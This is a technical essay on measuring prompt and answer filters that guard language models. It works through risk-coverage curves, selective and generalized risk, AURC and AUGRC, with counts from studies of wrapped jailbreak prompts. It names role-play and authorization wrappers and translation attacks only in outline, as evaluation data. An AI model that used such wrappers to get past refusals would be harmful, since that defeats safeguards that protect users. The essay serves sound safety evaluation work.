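# Risk-coverage curves for filters that block harmful prompts

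## What a prompt filter does and what is counted afterwards

A prompt filter is a program that checks each prompt a user sends to a large language model and decides whether to pass it on. Operators use these filters because models trained to refuse harmful requests sometimes answer them anyway. A risk-coverage curve shows how a filter performs as it gets stricter, by giving the share of the remaining prompts that lead to a harmful answer at each fraction of prompts blocked.

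The share of harmful answers among the prompts a filter lets through can rise as the filter blocks more, even while the number of harmful answers falls. In *Measuring the Wrong Thing*, Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026) sent 100 disguised harmful prompts to a model and got 27 harmful answers. A filter that blocked 35 of the prompts would have cut the harmful answers to 23, but raised the rate among the prompts it let through from 27% to 35%.

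### Score, threshold, decision

A prompt filter uses a classifier to assign each prompt x a score p(x), with higher scores for prompts that look more harmful. Given a threshold t, the filter blocks x if p(x) ≥ t and otherwise admits it. Admitting a prompt means letting it through to the model.

Cognetti and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail*, put Jev, a model that returns a probability for a judgment the developer specifies, in front of a small open-weight language model and set the threshold t to 0.5. The unprotected model answered 527 of 720 prompts labelled harmful, and with the filter it answered 17. Refusals on 250 benign prompts rose from 3 to 27. Lowering t blocks more prompts of both kinds. The scores do not depend on t, so an evaluator can score the prompts once, work out what the filter would have blocked at every threshold, and draw the curve without running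 the filter again.

*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes an input classifier that supplies scores and leaves the surrounding application to decide what to do with a high one. The application may block the prompt, ask the user to clarify, pass the prompt to a larger model or send it to a human reviewer. A consumer chatbot and a research environment may also apply different thresholds to the same scores. An evaluation has to count each of the application's actions as either blocking or admitting the prompt.

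Some filters check the answer instead of the prompt. *Safe responses matter* (2026) presents OutGuard, a filter of this kind for models that handle images as well as text. It runs several small classifiers on the model's internal activations and releases the generated text if more than half of them classify it as safe. Prompt filters and answer filters can give different results for the same exchange. Cognetti and Krishnamachari also tried a tiered version, in which the model answered prompts with middling scores and Jev then scored the answer without seeing the prompt. The question "What is suicide?" scored 0.59 as a prompt, high enough for the simple filter to block it, but the model's answer scored 0.03 and was allowed through.

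Results are counted the same way for prompt filters and answer filters, with a withheld answer taking the place of a blocked prompt, so everything below applies to both. In practice, an answer filter leaves its operator with a text that someone can judge, whereas a blocked prompt never gets an answer.

### Harmful request, wrapped prompt, realized harm

Three labels tend to run together in discussions of filters, and Luo and colleagues give each its own symbol.

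H indicates whether the underlying request is harmful, and a prompt with H = 1 is called harmful whether or not the model complies. W indicates whether the request is inside a wrapper, meaning text added to make the model comply, such as a role-play frame or a claim of special authorization. Y = 1 if the target model, the one the filter protects, produced an answer that a judge labels harmful. This event is called a realized harm.

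One label does not determine the others. Benign requests can be wrapped too, and Luo and colleagues put the same five wrapper templates around 100 benign requests and 100 harmful ones. Harmful requests can also succeed without a wrapper, as 5 of the 100 did, while most of the wrapped harmful prompts, 73 of 100, failed. Measuring how well a classifier recognizes harmful requests or wrappers therefore does not show how well it identifies the prompts that end in harm.

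H and W are properties of the prompt, but Y also depends on the target model, which affects every curve drawn from Y. Luo and colleagues therefore write Y with a subscript for the target model. In their counts, the same 100 wrapped harmful prompts produced 27 realized harms on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 70 on Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 and 10 on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, three open-weight models of similar size. A filter placed in front of all three will block the same prompts each time, but the remaining harm will differ.

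The count also depends on decoding, which is how a model picks each next word. The figure of 27 comes from one answer per prompt under greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next word. Most deployed systems sample at random to some degree, and users can ask again. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, sent 50 plain harmful requests to an older model, Llama 2-7B, 100 times each at an ordinary sampling setting. A judge that scored answers against a written rubric counted half of the requests as successes. In their main benchmark, the same judge had counted none of those requests as successes on that model. Repetition alone explains part of the difference. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^K, which is about 60% for p = 0.01 and K = 90.

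The number of harmful answers also depends on the judge. Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier, labelled 27 of the Llama answers harmful. Qwen3-14B, using a stricter rubric that counted only substantive, actionable compliance, labelled 14 of those 27 harmful. Luo and colleagues had no blinded human audit of these labels, so 27 is best read as Llama Guard's count rather than a verified total.

Cruder judges can make much larger errors. One common method counts any answer as a success for the attack if it contains no phrase from a list of refusals. Nguyen and colleagues tested attacks that translate the request into a little-used language, and counted 144 successes in 150 cases with this method but only 4 with the rubric judge. They read the 50 final answers from one of the models and found that 31 had only translated the request back into English. Cognetti and Krishnamachari also used a list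 of refusal phrases, so their results need the same caution. A co-author checked 40 of the unprotected model's answers to prompts labelled harmful and found that 6 were safe. The drop they report from 527 to 17 is therefore a drop in answers given, which closely approximates the drop in realized harms.

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the ideal criterion for undesirable behaviour, which evaluators can rarely apply directly, from the judge that stands in for it. Evaluators get all their numbers from the judge but use them to draw conclusions about safety as the criterion defines it. The paper is about the attack success rate, the fraction of attacks that a judge counts as successful. With one answer per prompt, this is the rate of realized harm in a test set of attacks, so the paper's cautions also apply to filter curves.

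### The two-by-two table

Fix the target model, the decoding, the judge and the threshold. Every prompt then falls into one of four cells, according to whether the filter blocks it and whether it leads to a harmful answer. These are the counts for the 100 wrapped harmful prompts, with Llama as the target and Llama Guard 3 as the judge:

| | Harmful answer | No harmful answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
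| Blocked | a = 4 | b = 31 | 35 |
| Admitted | c = 23 | d = 42 | 65 |
| Total | 27 | 73 | 100 |

The top row is hypothetical. A blocked prompt gets no answer, so a counts the blocked prompts that would have produced a harmful answer if the filter had let them through. Luo and colleagues could fill in this row because they generated answers to all 100 prompts without a filter and applied the filter to the records afterwards. They chose the threshold using only benign prompts. An operator whose filter is already live can see the bottom row and the total of 35 blocked prompts, but not how many of those 35 would have produced harmful answers.

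Most of the quantities in use come straight from these cells. Write N for the number of prompts, here 100.

| Quantity | Meaning | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraction blocked | blocked prompts divided by all prompts | (a + b) / N | 0.35 |
| Base harm rate | realized harms divided by all prompts when nothing is blocked | (a + c) / N | 0.27 |
| Admitted harm rate | realized harms among admitted prompts divided by admitted prompts | c / (c + d) | 23/65 = 0.354 |
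| Total harm | realized harms that remain after filtering, or that number divided by all prompts submitted | c, or c / N | 23, or 0.23 |
| Harm recall | share of would-be realized harms that the filter blocks | a / (a + c) | 4/27 = 0.148 |

The admitted harm rate is the 23 harmful prompts that got through divided by c + d, the number of prompts admitted. Total harm is the same 23 divided by N, the number of prompts that arrived. Each prompt the filter blocks reduces c + d but leaves N unchanged.

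In statistics, the admitted harm rate, c / (c + d), is called the false omission rate, the share of a diagnostic test's negative results that are wrong. Here the filter is a test for the condition "this prompt will lead to a harmful answer". A block is a positive result and an admission is a negative one, so c counts the false negatives and d the true negatives. One minus the false omission rate is the negative predictive value, here 42/65, or about 0.65.

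The predictive values of a medical test depend on how common the condition is among those tested, so a test with fixed sensitivity and specificity will have a different false omission rate in a different population. The same is true of a filter's admitted harm rate. Suppose a filter blocks would-be harms and failed attempts in the same proportions as in the table (4 in 27 and 31 in 73), but the base harm rate is 10% instead of 27%. The admitted harm rate then falls from 35% to about 14%, although the filter has not changed. An admitted harm rate is therefore hard to interpret without the base harm rate.

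The benign false-positive rate is the share of benign prompts that the filter blocks. It cannot be calculated from the second table, because it needs a separate set of prompts with H = 0. The 73 prompts in the table's "no harm" group all ask for something harmful. They count as "no harm" only because the attempt failed, so blocking them turns away no legitimate user. The usual false-positive rate for a two-by-two table, b / (b + d), or 31/73 here, is therefore not the benign false-positive rate. On held-out benign prompts, Luo and colleagues measured a rate of 5.7% at the threshold used in the table. They had aimed for 5%, which is an example of a benign budget, the highest benign false-positive rate an operator will accept.

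Each of these numbers needs a baseline, usually random blocking, which blocks each prompt with the same probability regardless of content.

Two other measures describe the score without using a threshold. Both are AUROCs (areas under the receiver operating characteristic curve). An AUROC is the probability that a random member of one group scores above a random member of another, and 0.5 is chance. Intent AUROC compares harmful prompts with benign ones, and outcome AUROC compares successful attacks with failed ones. The running example has 27 × 73 = 1,971 pairs of a success and a failure. Its outcome AUROC of 0.220 means that the success scored higher in roughly 22% of them, counting ties as half. The same score's intent AUROC on wrapped prompts was 0.803.

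### Where the curve comes from, and two meanings of "coverage"

Each table describes the filter at one threshold. Lowering the threshold a little moves some prompts from the bottom row to the top, which changes both the fraction blocked and the admitted harm rate. The filter's curve plots the admitted harm rate against the fraction blocked for every threshold. In the running example, two points on the curve are an admitted harm rate of 0.27 with nothing blocked and 0.354 with 35% blocked.

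The construction is much older than language models. Chow (1957) treated character recognition as a problem of statistical inference and assigned weights to errors, correct recognitions and rejections, in which the machine declines to name the character. Chow (1970) made this into a general cost model, which *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) sets out in modern notation. Wrong labels and rejections each have their own cost, and the best rule is to reject an input whenever the expected loss from labelling it exceeds the cost of rejecting it.

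*On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) named the risk-coverage trade-off. It pairs a classifier with a selection function g(x), which is 1 when the classifier accepts the input and 0 when it rejects it. A value in between is the probability of accepting the input. Coverage is the average of g over all inputs, and risk is the average loss on the accepted inputs. For a prompt filter, let g be 1 for admitted prompts and 0 for blocked ones, and let the loss be 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise. The risk is then the admitted harm rate, which is the fraction of admitted prompts that get a harmful answer.

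The formulas carry over exactly, but the expectation that rejecting more examples reduces the risk does not automatically carry over with them. *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues, 2025) describes rejection as having this effect, which is reasonable for a classifier that abstains where it is likely to be wrong. The expectation relies on the score ordering inputs by their expected loss, as Franc and colleagues require of what they call a proper uncertainty score. A score trained to recognize harmful requests orders prompts by apparent intent, which may differ from their order by expected loss because the loss comes from a different system, the target model.

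Zhou and colleagues also note an objection from Traub and colleagues, who argued in 2024 that measures based only on accepted predictions are not enough and proposed averaging the risk of undetected failures over all predictions. For a filter at one threshold, this corresponds to total harm divided by the number of all prompts, which is 0.23 in the table.

El-Yaniv and Wiener, and the selective classification literature after them, use "coverage" to mean the fraction accepted. Luo and colleagues use it to mean the fraction blocked, so their "50% coverage" means that the filter has removed half the prompts. The filter in the table has a coverage of 65% in the first sense and 35% in the second, an ambiguity that the phrase "fraction blocked" avoids.

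Coverage can mean the fraction of prompts accepted or the fraction blocked, and switching between the two flips the plot left to right. When the horizontal axis shows the fraction accepted, the risk curve rises to the right for an ordinary selective classifier, whose errors become rarer as it rejects more. When the axis shows the fraction blocked, the curve rises to the right for a filter whose harm rate among admitted prompts gets worse as it blocks more. The two curves look alike on a plot labelled only "coverage".

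## How to read the harm rate among admitted prompts beside total harm

To draw a filter's curve, an evaluator needs to know what score the filter gave each test prompt and whether the model produced a harmful answer to it when run without the filter. The evaluator sorts the prompts from highest score to lowest and blocks them one at a time from the top. After each step, they recompute the admitted harm rate and plot it against the fraction blocked.

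In the running example, the curve starts at 27/100. Blocking the highest-scoring prompt raises the rate to 27/99, or 0.273, if that prompt is a failed attack, and lowers it to 26/99, or 0.263, if it is a successful one. No threshold can separate tied prompts. *ShiftGuard* (2026), a study of image classifiers, builds its curves from the other end, accepting one prediction at a time. It averages over the possible orders within a tied group so that the curve does not depend on how the file was sorted.

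### The published curve and the counts behind it

Luo and colleagues report that their harmfulness score has an admitted harm rate of 0.27 with no prompts blocked, 0.289 with 10% blocked, 0.300 with 20%, 0.329 with 30%, 0.383 with 40% and 0.420 with 50%. Multiplying each rate by the number of prompts admitted gives the number of harmful answers. With 10% blocked, 0.289 × 90 = 26.01, so 26 harmful answers remain. The rounded rates are precise enough to determine each count, since one harmful answer more or fewer would change the rate by at least 0.01.

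| Prompts blocked | Prompts admitted | Harmful answers remaining | Admitted harm rate | Total harm / all prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 27 | 0.270 | 0.27 |
| 10 | 90 | 26 | 0.289 | 0.26 |
| 20 | 80 | 24 | 0.300 | 0.24 |
| 30 | 70 | 23 | 0.329 | 0.23 |
| 40 | 60 | 23 | 0.383 | 0.23 |
| 50 | 50 | 21 | 0.420 | 0.21 |

The harm rate among admitted prompts rises by more than half, while the number of harmful answers falls from 27 to 21. Both changes occur because the filter blocked 50 prompts, 6 of them successful attacks and 44 failed ones. This cut the failed attacks among admitted prompts from 73 to 29, so the 21 harmful answers make up a larger share of a smaller group.

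When the number of blocked prompts rises from 30 to 40, the harm rate among admitted prompts rises from 0.329 to 0.383, only because fewer prompts are admitted. The ten additional blocks stopped no successful attack, so total harm stayed at 23. The threshold from the two-by-two table, with 35 prompts blocked and 23 harmful answers admitted, lies in this range.

Luo and colleagues also tried a stricter threshold, aiming for a benign false-positive rate of 10%. It blocked 67 of the 100 prompts, including 8 that would have succeeded. That left 19 harmful answers among the 33 admitted prompts, a rate of 0.576. Someone who saw only the admitted harm rates would think the filter had made things much worse, even though it removed 30% of the harmful answers.

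### Selective risk and generalized risk

The two columns have names in the selective classification literature. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, distinguish selective risk from generalized risk. Let y_i be 1 if prompt i would get a harmful answer and 0 otherwise, and let g be the selection function, 1 for admitted prompts and 0 for blocked ones. Then, summing over all N prompts:

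selective risk = Σ y_i g(x_i) / Σ g(x_i)

generalized risk = Σ y_i g(x_i) / N

Selective risk estimates P(harm given admitted), the harm rate among admitted prompts. Generalized risk estimates P(harm and admitted), which is total harm divided by the number of prompts submitted. Generalized risk equals selective risk times the fraction of prompts admitted. With 35 prompts blocked, it is 0.354 × 0.65 = 0.23.

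Generalized risk can only fall or stay level as a filter blocks more prompts, because N is fixed and blocking a prompt cannot add a harmful answer. If a plot of it rises with the fraction blocked, either there is a mistake or the model's answers changed between runs. Selective risk can rise as well as fall, and it becomes erratic when the filter admits very few prompts. With two prompts left it can only be 0, 0.5 or 1, and with none left it is undefined.

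### Which rate answers whose question

Selective risk is useful to someone who deals with prompts after the filter has admitted them. Traub and colleagues give the medical example of a patient whose prediction the system has accepted, and who wants to know how likely it is to be wrong. A figure that also averages in the predictions the system rejected would not help this patient. A reviewer who reads the answers to admitted prompts is in the same position, as is an engineer deciding whether those answers need a further check. In the running example, about one in three of the answers the reviewer reads will be harmful.

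Within this group of prompts, admission raises the probability of a harmful answer from 27% to 35%, so the reviewer would also be wrong to treat it as a good sign. Luo and colleagues similarly say that their rising curve matters for what someone downstream may infer from a prompt having passed.

An operator who has to account for the harm a service causes needs to know the number of harmful answers per 100 prompts submitted (the generalized risk), or simply the total number of harmful answers. Calculating the generalized risk from the harm rate among admitted prompts also requires the fraction of prompts admitted.

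A much more effective filter can also reduce total harm without lowering the harm rate among admitted prompts. The filter that Cognetti and Krishnamachari tested blocked 698 of the 720 prompts labelled harmful, and the model answered 17 of the 22 that got through. The rate among admitted prompts was therefore 77%, compared with 73% without a filter, though 22 prompts are too few to show that the rate got worse. An operator who measures total harm would count only 17 answers across all 720 prompts, but a reviewer who receives one of the 22 admitted prompts should still expect that the model answered it.

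A bad filter can also score well on either measure alone. Blocking every prompt brings total harm to zero. An operator can lower the harm rate among admitted prompts without stopping any attacks, by admitting more harmless prompts. Reporting both measures with the fraction of prompts blocked shows when either has happened.

### Averaging over thresholds

Researchers comparing many scores often want one number per score instead of a curve. The usual choice is the area under the risk-coverage curve, or AURC. With R_k for the admitted harm rate when k prompts remain admitted,

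AURC = (R_1 + R_2 + … + R_N) / N.

Franc and colleagues interpret this as the expected performance if the fraction of prompts admitted is uniformly random. A filter that admits one prompt in 100 then has the same weight as one that admits 65 in 100, although hardly any operator would run the stricter filter.

This gives great weight to a few harmful answers at the end of the ranking. Number the prompts from the safe-looking end, so that position 1 has the lowest score and is the last to be blocked. A harmful answer at position k is among the admitted prompts whenever k or more remain, and when j prompts remain it adds 1/j to the admitted harm rate. Its contribution to AURC is therefore (1/k + 1/(k+1) + … + 1/N) / N. Generalized risk adds a constant 1/N for the same answer at each of those thresholds, so averaging generalized risk gives a contribution of (N − k + 1)/N². (The appendix by Traub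 and colleagues prints N − k − 1 in the numerator, but the sum has N − k + 1 terms.) With 100 prompts, the contributions are:

| Position from the safe-looking end | Added to the average of selective risk | Added to the average of generalized risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0519 | 0.0100 |
| 2 | 0.0419 | 0.0099 |
| 10 | 0.0236 | 0.0091 |
| 50 | 0.0071 | 0.0051 |
| 100 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |

A harmful answer to the safest-looking prompt adds about seven times as much to AURC as one in the middle of the ranking, but only twice as much to the average of generalized risk. Zhou and colleagues derive the same weights for AURC and show that in a large population they approach −ln(u), where u is the fraction of prompts that look at least as safe. The weights average to one, so AURC is the overall risk reweighted by rank. Integrating −ln(u) gives the safest-looking tenth of the prompts 33% of the total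 weight, compared with 19% under generalized risk.

Suppose two filters each rank ten prompts, two of which lead to harm. Filter A puts the harmful prompts at positions 1 and 10, and filter B puts them at positions 5 and 6. Both filters have an outcome AUROC of exactly 0.5 and the same average generalized risk, but A's AURC is 0.303 and B's is 0.149. The difference comes entirely from where the harmful prompts rank, and mostly from the one that A would block last.

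The overweighting matters more for a score that ranks successful attacks low. In the running example, 21 of the 27 successes are in the lower-scoring half, which gets most of the weight in AURC. The judge's mistakes also affect AURC more in that half. If Llama Guard 3 wrongly labelled the answer to the lowest-scoring prompt as harmful, that label would add 0.052 to AURC.

### The AUGRC and its value in the running example

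Traub and colleagues propose averaging generalized risk instead, and call the result the area under the generalized risk-coverage curve, or AUGRC. For a yes-or-no harm label it has a closed form. Write r for the base harm rate and A for the outcome AUROC:

AUGRC = (1 − A) · r · (1 − r) + r²/2

Suppose we draw two prompts at random. The term r²/2 comes from pairs in which both prompts lead to harm, and (1 − A) · r · (1 − r) comes from pairs in which only one does and the filter gives that prompt the lower score. Traub and colleagues describe the sum as the probability of drawing a pair of either kind. Strictly, it is half that probability, because both prompts lead to harm with probability r² and exactly one does with probability 2r(1 − r).

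With r = 0.27 and A = 0.220, the mixed pairs contribute 0.78 × 0.27 × 0.73 = 0.154 and the harmful pairs contribute 0.036, for an AUGRC of about 0.190. This means that if an operator picked the fraction blocked at random, there would be on average about 19 harmful answers per 100 prompts submitted. A random order has A = 0.5 and gives an AUGRC of 0.135, half the base harm rate. A perfect order, in which every successful attack scores above every failure, gives 0.036.

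The published counts allow a rough check. Straight lines joining the six points in the table, the point with 67 blocked, and the end of the curve (everything blocked, no harm) enclose an area of 0.185.

Most of that range may be irrelevant to a given service. Traub and colleagues suggest a partial AUGRC for cases where some thresholds are ruled out. In the running example, the average over the part of the range where the filter blocks at most half the prompts is 24 harmful answers per 100 prompts submitted. This figure is more informative than the full-range average of 19 for an operator who would never block more than half the prompts.

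The method of computing the area can matter when the differences are small. *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?* (Kuboyama, 2026) joins neighbouring points with straight lines, which gives position k a weight of (N − k + ½)/N² and agrees exactly with the closed form. Summing the plain steps, as in the table of weights above, adds 1/(2N²) for each error, here a would-be harm. Kuboyama notes that this can change a comparison. It could do so when the filters protect different models, but not when they protect the same model on the same prompts, because both then have the same would-be harms and the same amount is added to each area.

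### What Traub and colleagues tested, and later work

Traub and colleagues compared AURC and AUGRC on 13 ways of scoring a classifier's confidence, over six image datasets. On five of the six, switching from AURC to AUGRC changed the three best methods. The rankings under each metric were stable across 500 resamples of each test set, which suggests that the changes come from the metrics and not from chance in the test data.

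In one of their cases, on the image dataset CIFAR-10, AURC ranks two methods, DG-Res and MCD-PE, in the wrong order. DG-Res had a more accurate classifier and a better ranking of its errors, yet in the full comparison it came eighth by AURC, while MCD-PE came fifth. By AUGRC, DG-Res came third and MCD-PE seventh. DG-Res made 446 errors, and four made with very high confidence produced the first four peaks in its selective risk curve. The researchers found that the images behind these high-confidence errors were ambiguous or wrongly labelled.

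This is good evidence that the choice of metric matters in practice, though all of it concerns image classifiers. Nobody has shown how often changing the metric would change the ranking of prompt filters. The arithmetic of the weights is the same for both, and I expect the problem to be at least as large for prompt filters because automated judges disagree so much about which answers are harmful.

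AURC is still widely used. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling* (2026) reports a normalized version, which subtracts the AURC of a perfect order and divides by the gap between the AURCs of a perfect and a random order. For a base harm rate of 0.27, those AURCs are about 0.040 and 0.27, and a score that does worse than random gets a normalized value above 1. Normalizing makes the numbers easier to read but doesn't change the weights, which is why Traub and colleagues reject it as a remedy. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) also uses AURC to compare methods with an adjustable threshold. Models trained to abstain give only one point each, so for those it compares risk at the same coverage.

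*One Score, Two Decisions* (2026), a paper on the diagnosis of rare diseases, raises a more pointed reservation about AUGRC. When two scores have the same base accuracy, r is the same for both, and the closed form makes AUGRC a linear function of AUROC. The two metrics must then rank the scores identically, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Likewise, for one target model, one judge and one set of prompts, AUGRC ranks filters exactly as outcome AUROC does. AUGRC adds a scale, in harmful answers per prompt submitted, and a way to compare systems whose base harm rates differ.

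The area under a risk-coverage curve doesn't show which filter is better at the threshold an operator will use. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) describes a selection policy that does best when it accepts 50 to 70% of cases but does worse than an alternative at 80%. Its area looks favourable, but an operator who needs to accept 80% of cases would do better with another policy.

Kuboyama's main result is about how many labels such comparisons require. Two classifiers can make identical predictions and still differ in AUGRC, because they rank the same errors differently. Across 108 comparisons on nine datasets, the smallest set of labels that could have settled which classifier had the lower AUGRC contained 56 to 57% of the labels on average, even with hindsight about which labels to read. Filters in front of one model likewise share every answer and differ only in how they rank the prompts.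 An evaluator who judges only a small sample of the answers will therefore often be unable to tell for certain which filter has the lower AUGRC on the full set.

### Replacing the harm label with a severity score

So far every harmful answer has counted as 1, whether it gave working instructions for a weapon or a vague paragraph that a strict judge would dismiss. Traub and colleagues define both risks for any non-negative error function, so an evaluator can replace y_i with a severity s_i, set to 0 for a harmless answer, without changing the rest of the formulas. Selective risk then becomes the average severity per admitted prompt, and generalized risk becomes the total severity from admitted prompts divided by the number of prompts submitted.

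Weighting harm by severity can reverse the direction of a curve. In the running example, the filter blocks 35 prompts, stopping four attacks that would have succeeded and admitting 23 that do. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the four had severity 9 and each of the 23 had severity 1. Total severity falls from 59 to 23, and severity per admitted prompt falls from 0.59 to 0.35, although the yes-or-no harm rate rises from 0.27 to 0.35. If the two severities are swapped, total severity falls only from 211 to 207, while severity per admitted prompt rises from 2.1 to 3.2.

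When harms are scored by severity, the closed form for AUGRC no longer applies, because it relies on AUROC, which needs two groups. The evaluator must instead multiply each severity by the weight for its position and sum the results. Severity scores also make averaging selective risk even riskier. In a set of 100 prompts, a harm of severity 10 that the filter ranked least suspicious would add 0.52 to AURC and 0.10 to AUGRC.

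Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *UtilityBench*, argue that Traub and colleagues only partly dealt with unequal consequences, because their motivation and tests stayed within selective classification. *UtilityBench* rates how serious a failure would be on each of 15,000 questions. Language-model judges compared the questions four at a time and picked the ones where failure would matter most and least, and a statistical model turned these choices into a continuous scale. Human annotators checked a selection. The benchmark then averages utility over all questions, including those the system declines, so it uses the same denominator as generalized risk.

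Three of the 20 tested models gave correct answers to almost the same share of the answerable questions, between 60.5 and 61.0%, but their cost-weighted scores ranged from 0.75 to 0.82. Part of that gap reflects how well each model declined questions it should not have answered, so severity does not explain all of it.

Lei and colleagues also derive a rule for when a system should answer. If a correct answer scores 1, a wrong answer scores −L and a refusal scores −C, the system should answer only when its probability of being correct is at least (L − C)/(1 + L). With C = 2, this minimum is 50% for L = 5 and 94% for L = 50. A filter that applies one threshold to every prompt can follow such a rule only if its score reflects severity as well as probability.

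For harmful answers, the harder problem is getting a useful severity score. *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (2026) records both a yes-or-no harm label and a continuous risk score for each configuration it tests, so the two can at least be compared. Luo and colleagues used a graded rubric as a substitute for StrongREJECT, a published scale for judging answers to harmful requests. The substitute marked about 30% of word-for-word refusals as successful attacks, and they excluded its results from their statistical conclusions. In a severity-weighted curve, a grader like that would count refusals as harm and inflate both risks, so an evaluator should first check that the grader gives a set of plain refusals scores of zero.

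## When the harm rate among admitted prompts rises

A filter raises the harm rate among admitted prompts when the prompts it blocks are less likely to lead to harm than the average prompt it receives. In the running example, 27 of the 100 prompts would lead to a harmful answer, but only 4 of the 35 blocked prompts (11%) would. The other 23 are among the 65 admitted prompts, so the harm rate rises from 27% to 35%.

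### The condition

Suppose N prompts would lead to H harmful answers without a filter. The filter blocks n of the prompts, of which h would have led to harm. The harm rate rises when

(H − h)/(N − n) > H/N.

Multiplying both sides by N(N − n) gives NH − Nh > NH − nH, and cancelling NH leaves Nh < nH. Dividing by Nn or by NH turns this into two readable conditions:

h/n < H/N (the blocked prompts are less harmful than average)

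h/H < n/N (harm recall is below the fraction blocked)

Every step is reversible, so each condition holds exactly when the rate rises. This requires only that H is above zero and that the filter blocks some prompts but not all. Both conditions hold in the example, where 0.114 is below 0.27 and 0.148 is below 0.35.

The filter blocks 14.8% of the 27 successful attacks and 42.5% of the 73 failed ones. The fraction blocked overall is the average of these two shares, weighted by the number of attacks in each group. Harm recall, the share of successful attacks blocked, is therefore below the overall fraction exactly when it is below the share of failed attacks blocked. Luo and colleagues estimate the difference, successful minus failed, at −27.7 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −44.8 to −8.8. The interval is wide because there are only 27 successes, but it excludes zero, so the rise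 in the harm rate is unlikely to be due to chance in the choice of prompts.

The condition also has a link to outcome AUROC. Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta (2026), in *The Margin Knows the Background*, derive an identity for the share of a group that an image classifier answers at each threshold. If the group is the set of would-be harms and "answered" becomes "blocked", the identity gives the average shortfall of harm recall below the fraction blocked, taken over all fractions from 0 to 1:

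average of (fraction blocked − harm recall) = (1 − r)(½ − A),

where r is the base harm rate and A the outcome AUROC. With r = 0.27 and A = 0.220, the average shortfall is 20 points, which happens to be the shortfall at 35% blocked as well. Any score with an outcome AUROC below 0.5 must raise the admitted harm rate at some thresholds, though the AUROC alone does not settle which ones.

### The size of the rise

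Let B be 1 for a blocked prompt and 0 for an admitted one, and let Y be 1 for a prompt that would lead to harm. Write f for the fraction blocked. By the definition of covariance, the share of prompts that are both blocked and harmful is fr + Cov(B, Y). Subtracting this from r leaves the share that are admitted and harmful, and dividing by the fraction admitted gives

admitted harm rate = (r − fr − Cov(B, Y))/(1 − f) = r − Cov(B, Y)/(1 − f).

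In the example, 4% of the prompts are both blocked and harmful. If blocking were unrelated to harm, the figure would be 0.35 × 0.27, or 9.45%. The covariance is the difference, −0.0545. Dividing its magnitude by 0.65, the share of prompts admitted, gives a rise of 8.4 points in the harm rate, from 27.0% among all prompts to 35.4% among admitted ones.

Survey statisticians use the same identity to work out how far a sample's average is from the average of the population. *Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (2023) sets out a version that Meng published in 2018. For a sample of m people from a population of N,

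sample mean − population mean = ρ × √((N − m)/m) × σ.

Here ρ is the correlation between the outcome and being in the sample, and σ is the standard deviation of the outcome. The formula is exact for any sample, random or not, as *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026) points out. With the admitted prompts as the sample, the formula gives 0.257 × 0.734 × 0.444 = 0.084 again.

The survey version separates the effect of the score from the effect of the filter's strictness. The correlation between admission and harm, 0.257 in the example, depends on which prompts the filter admits. The square root depends only on the share it blocks, and is 0.33 with 10% blocked, 1 with half blocked and 3 with 90% blocked. If a filter blocked 90% of these prompts, a correlation of just 0.1 would raise the harm rate among admitted prompts by 13 points. A very strict filter can therefore have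 a much higher admitted harm rate even if its score is only slightly worse than random.

### From one threshold to the next

The comparison so far has been with no filter at all. To know whether the curve rises between two thresholds, an evaluator has to compare the newly blocked prompts with the ones that the filter was still admitting. If A prompts are still admitted, with a harm rate of R, and the filter blocks another m of them, with a harm rate of q, then the admitted harm rate changes by

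(R − q) × m/(A − m).

It rises if q is below R. The published counts give q for each step:

| Prompts newly blocked | Would-be harms among them | Their harm rate | Admitted harm rate before | Admitted harm rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st to 10th | 1 | 0.10 | 0.270 | 0.289 |
| 11th to 20th | 2 | 0.20 | 0.289 | 0.300 |
| 21st to 30th | 1 | 0.10 | 0.300 | 0.329 |
| 31st to 40th | 0 | 0.00 | 0.329 | 0.383 |
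| 41st to 50th | 2 | 0.20 | 0.383 | 0.420 |
| 51st to 67th | 2 | 0.12 | 0.420 | 0.576 |

Once the curve has risen, it takes a more harmful slice to bring it down. Suppose that 3 of the ten prompts after the 50th would have led to harm. Although that 30% rate is above the base harm rate, blocking all ten would raise the admitted harm rate from 0.42 to 0.45. If 6 of the ten would have led to harm, the admitted harm rate would fall to 0.375, still well above the 0.27 it started from. A filter can therefore do worse on this measure than no filter, even where its curve is falling.

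The harm rates on both sides of the threshold can even rise together. Before the filter blocks the 41st to 50th prompts, the harm rate is 4/40, or 0.10, in the blocked group and 0.383 in the admitted group. Afterwards the rates are 6/50, or 0.12, and 0.420. Both rates rise, although no answer has changed, because the ten newly blocked prompts have a harm rate of 2/10, or 0.20, which is higher than the blocked group's earlier rate and lower than the admitted group's.

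An operator cannot rely on tightening the filter to bring the admitted harm rate within a limit α. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) addresses the equivalent problem of choosing a confidence threshold for a classifier that can abstain, with a guarantee on the error rate among accepted cases. Applied to filters, its loss function assigns 1 to an admitted harmful prompt, 0 to an admitted harmless one and α to any blocked prompt. The admitted harm rate is within the limit exactly when the average loss is at most α. Blocking a harmful prompt lowers the loss, but blocking a harmless one raises it, so the average can rise or fall as the filter gets stricter. With α = 0.30, the 100 prompts have an average loss of 0.27 without a filter and 0.335 with 35 blocked, so only the unfiltered service meets the limit.

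### Why total harm cannot rise, and when it can

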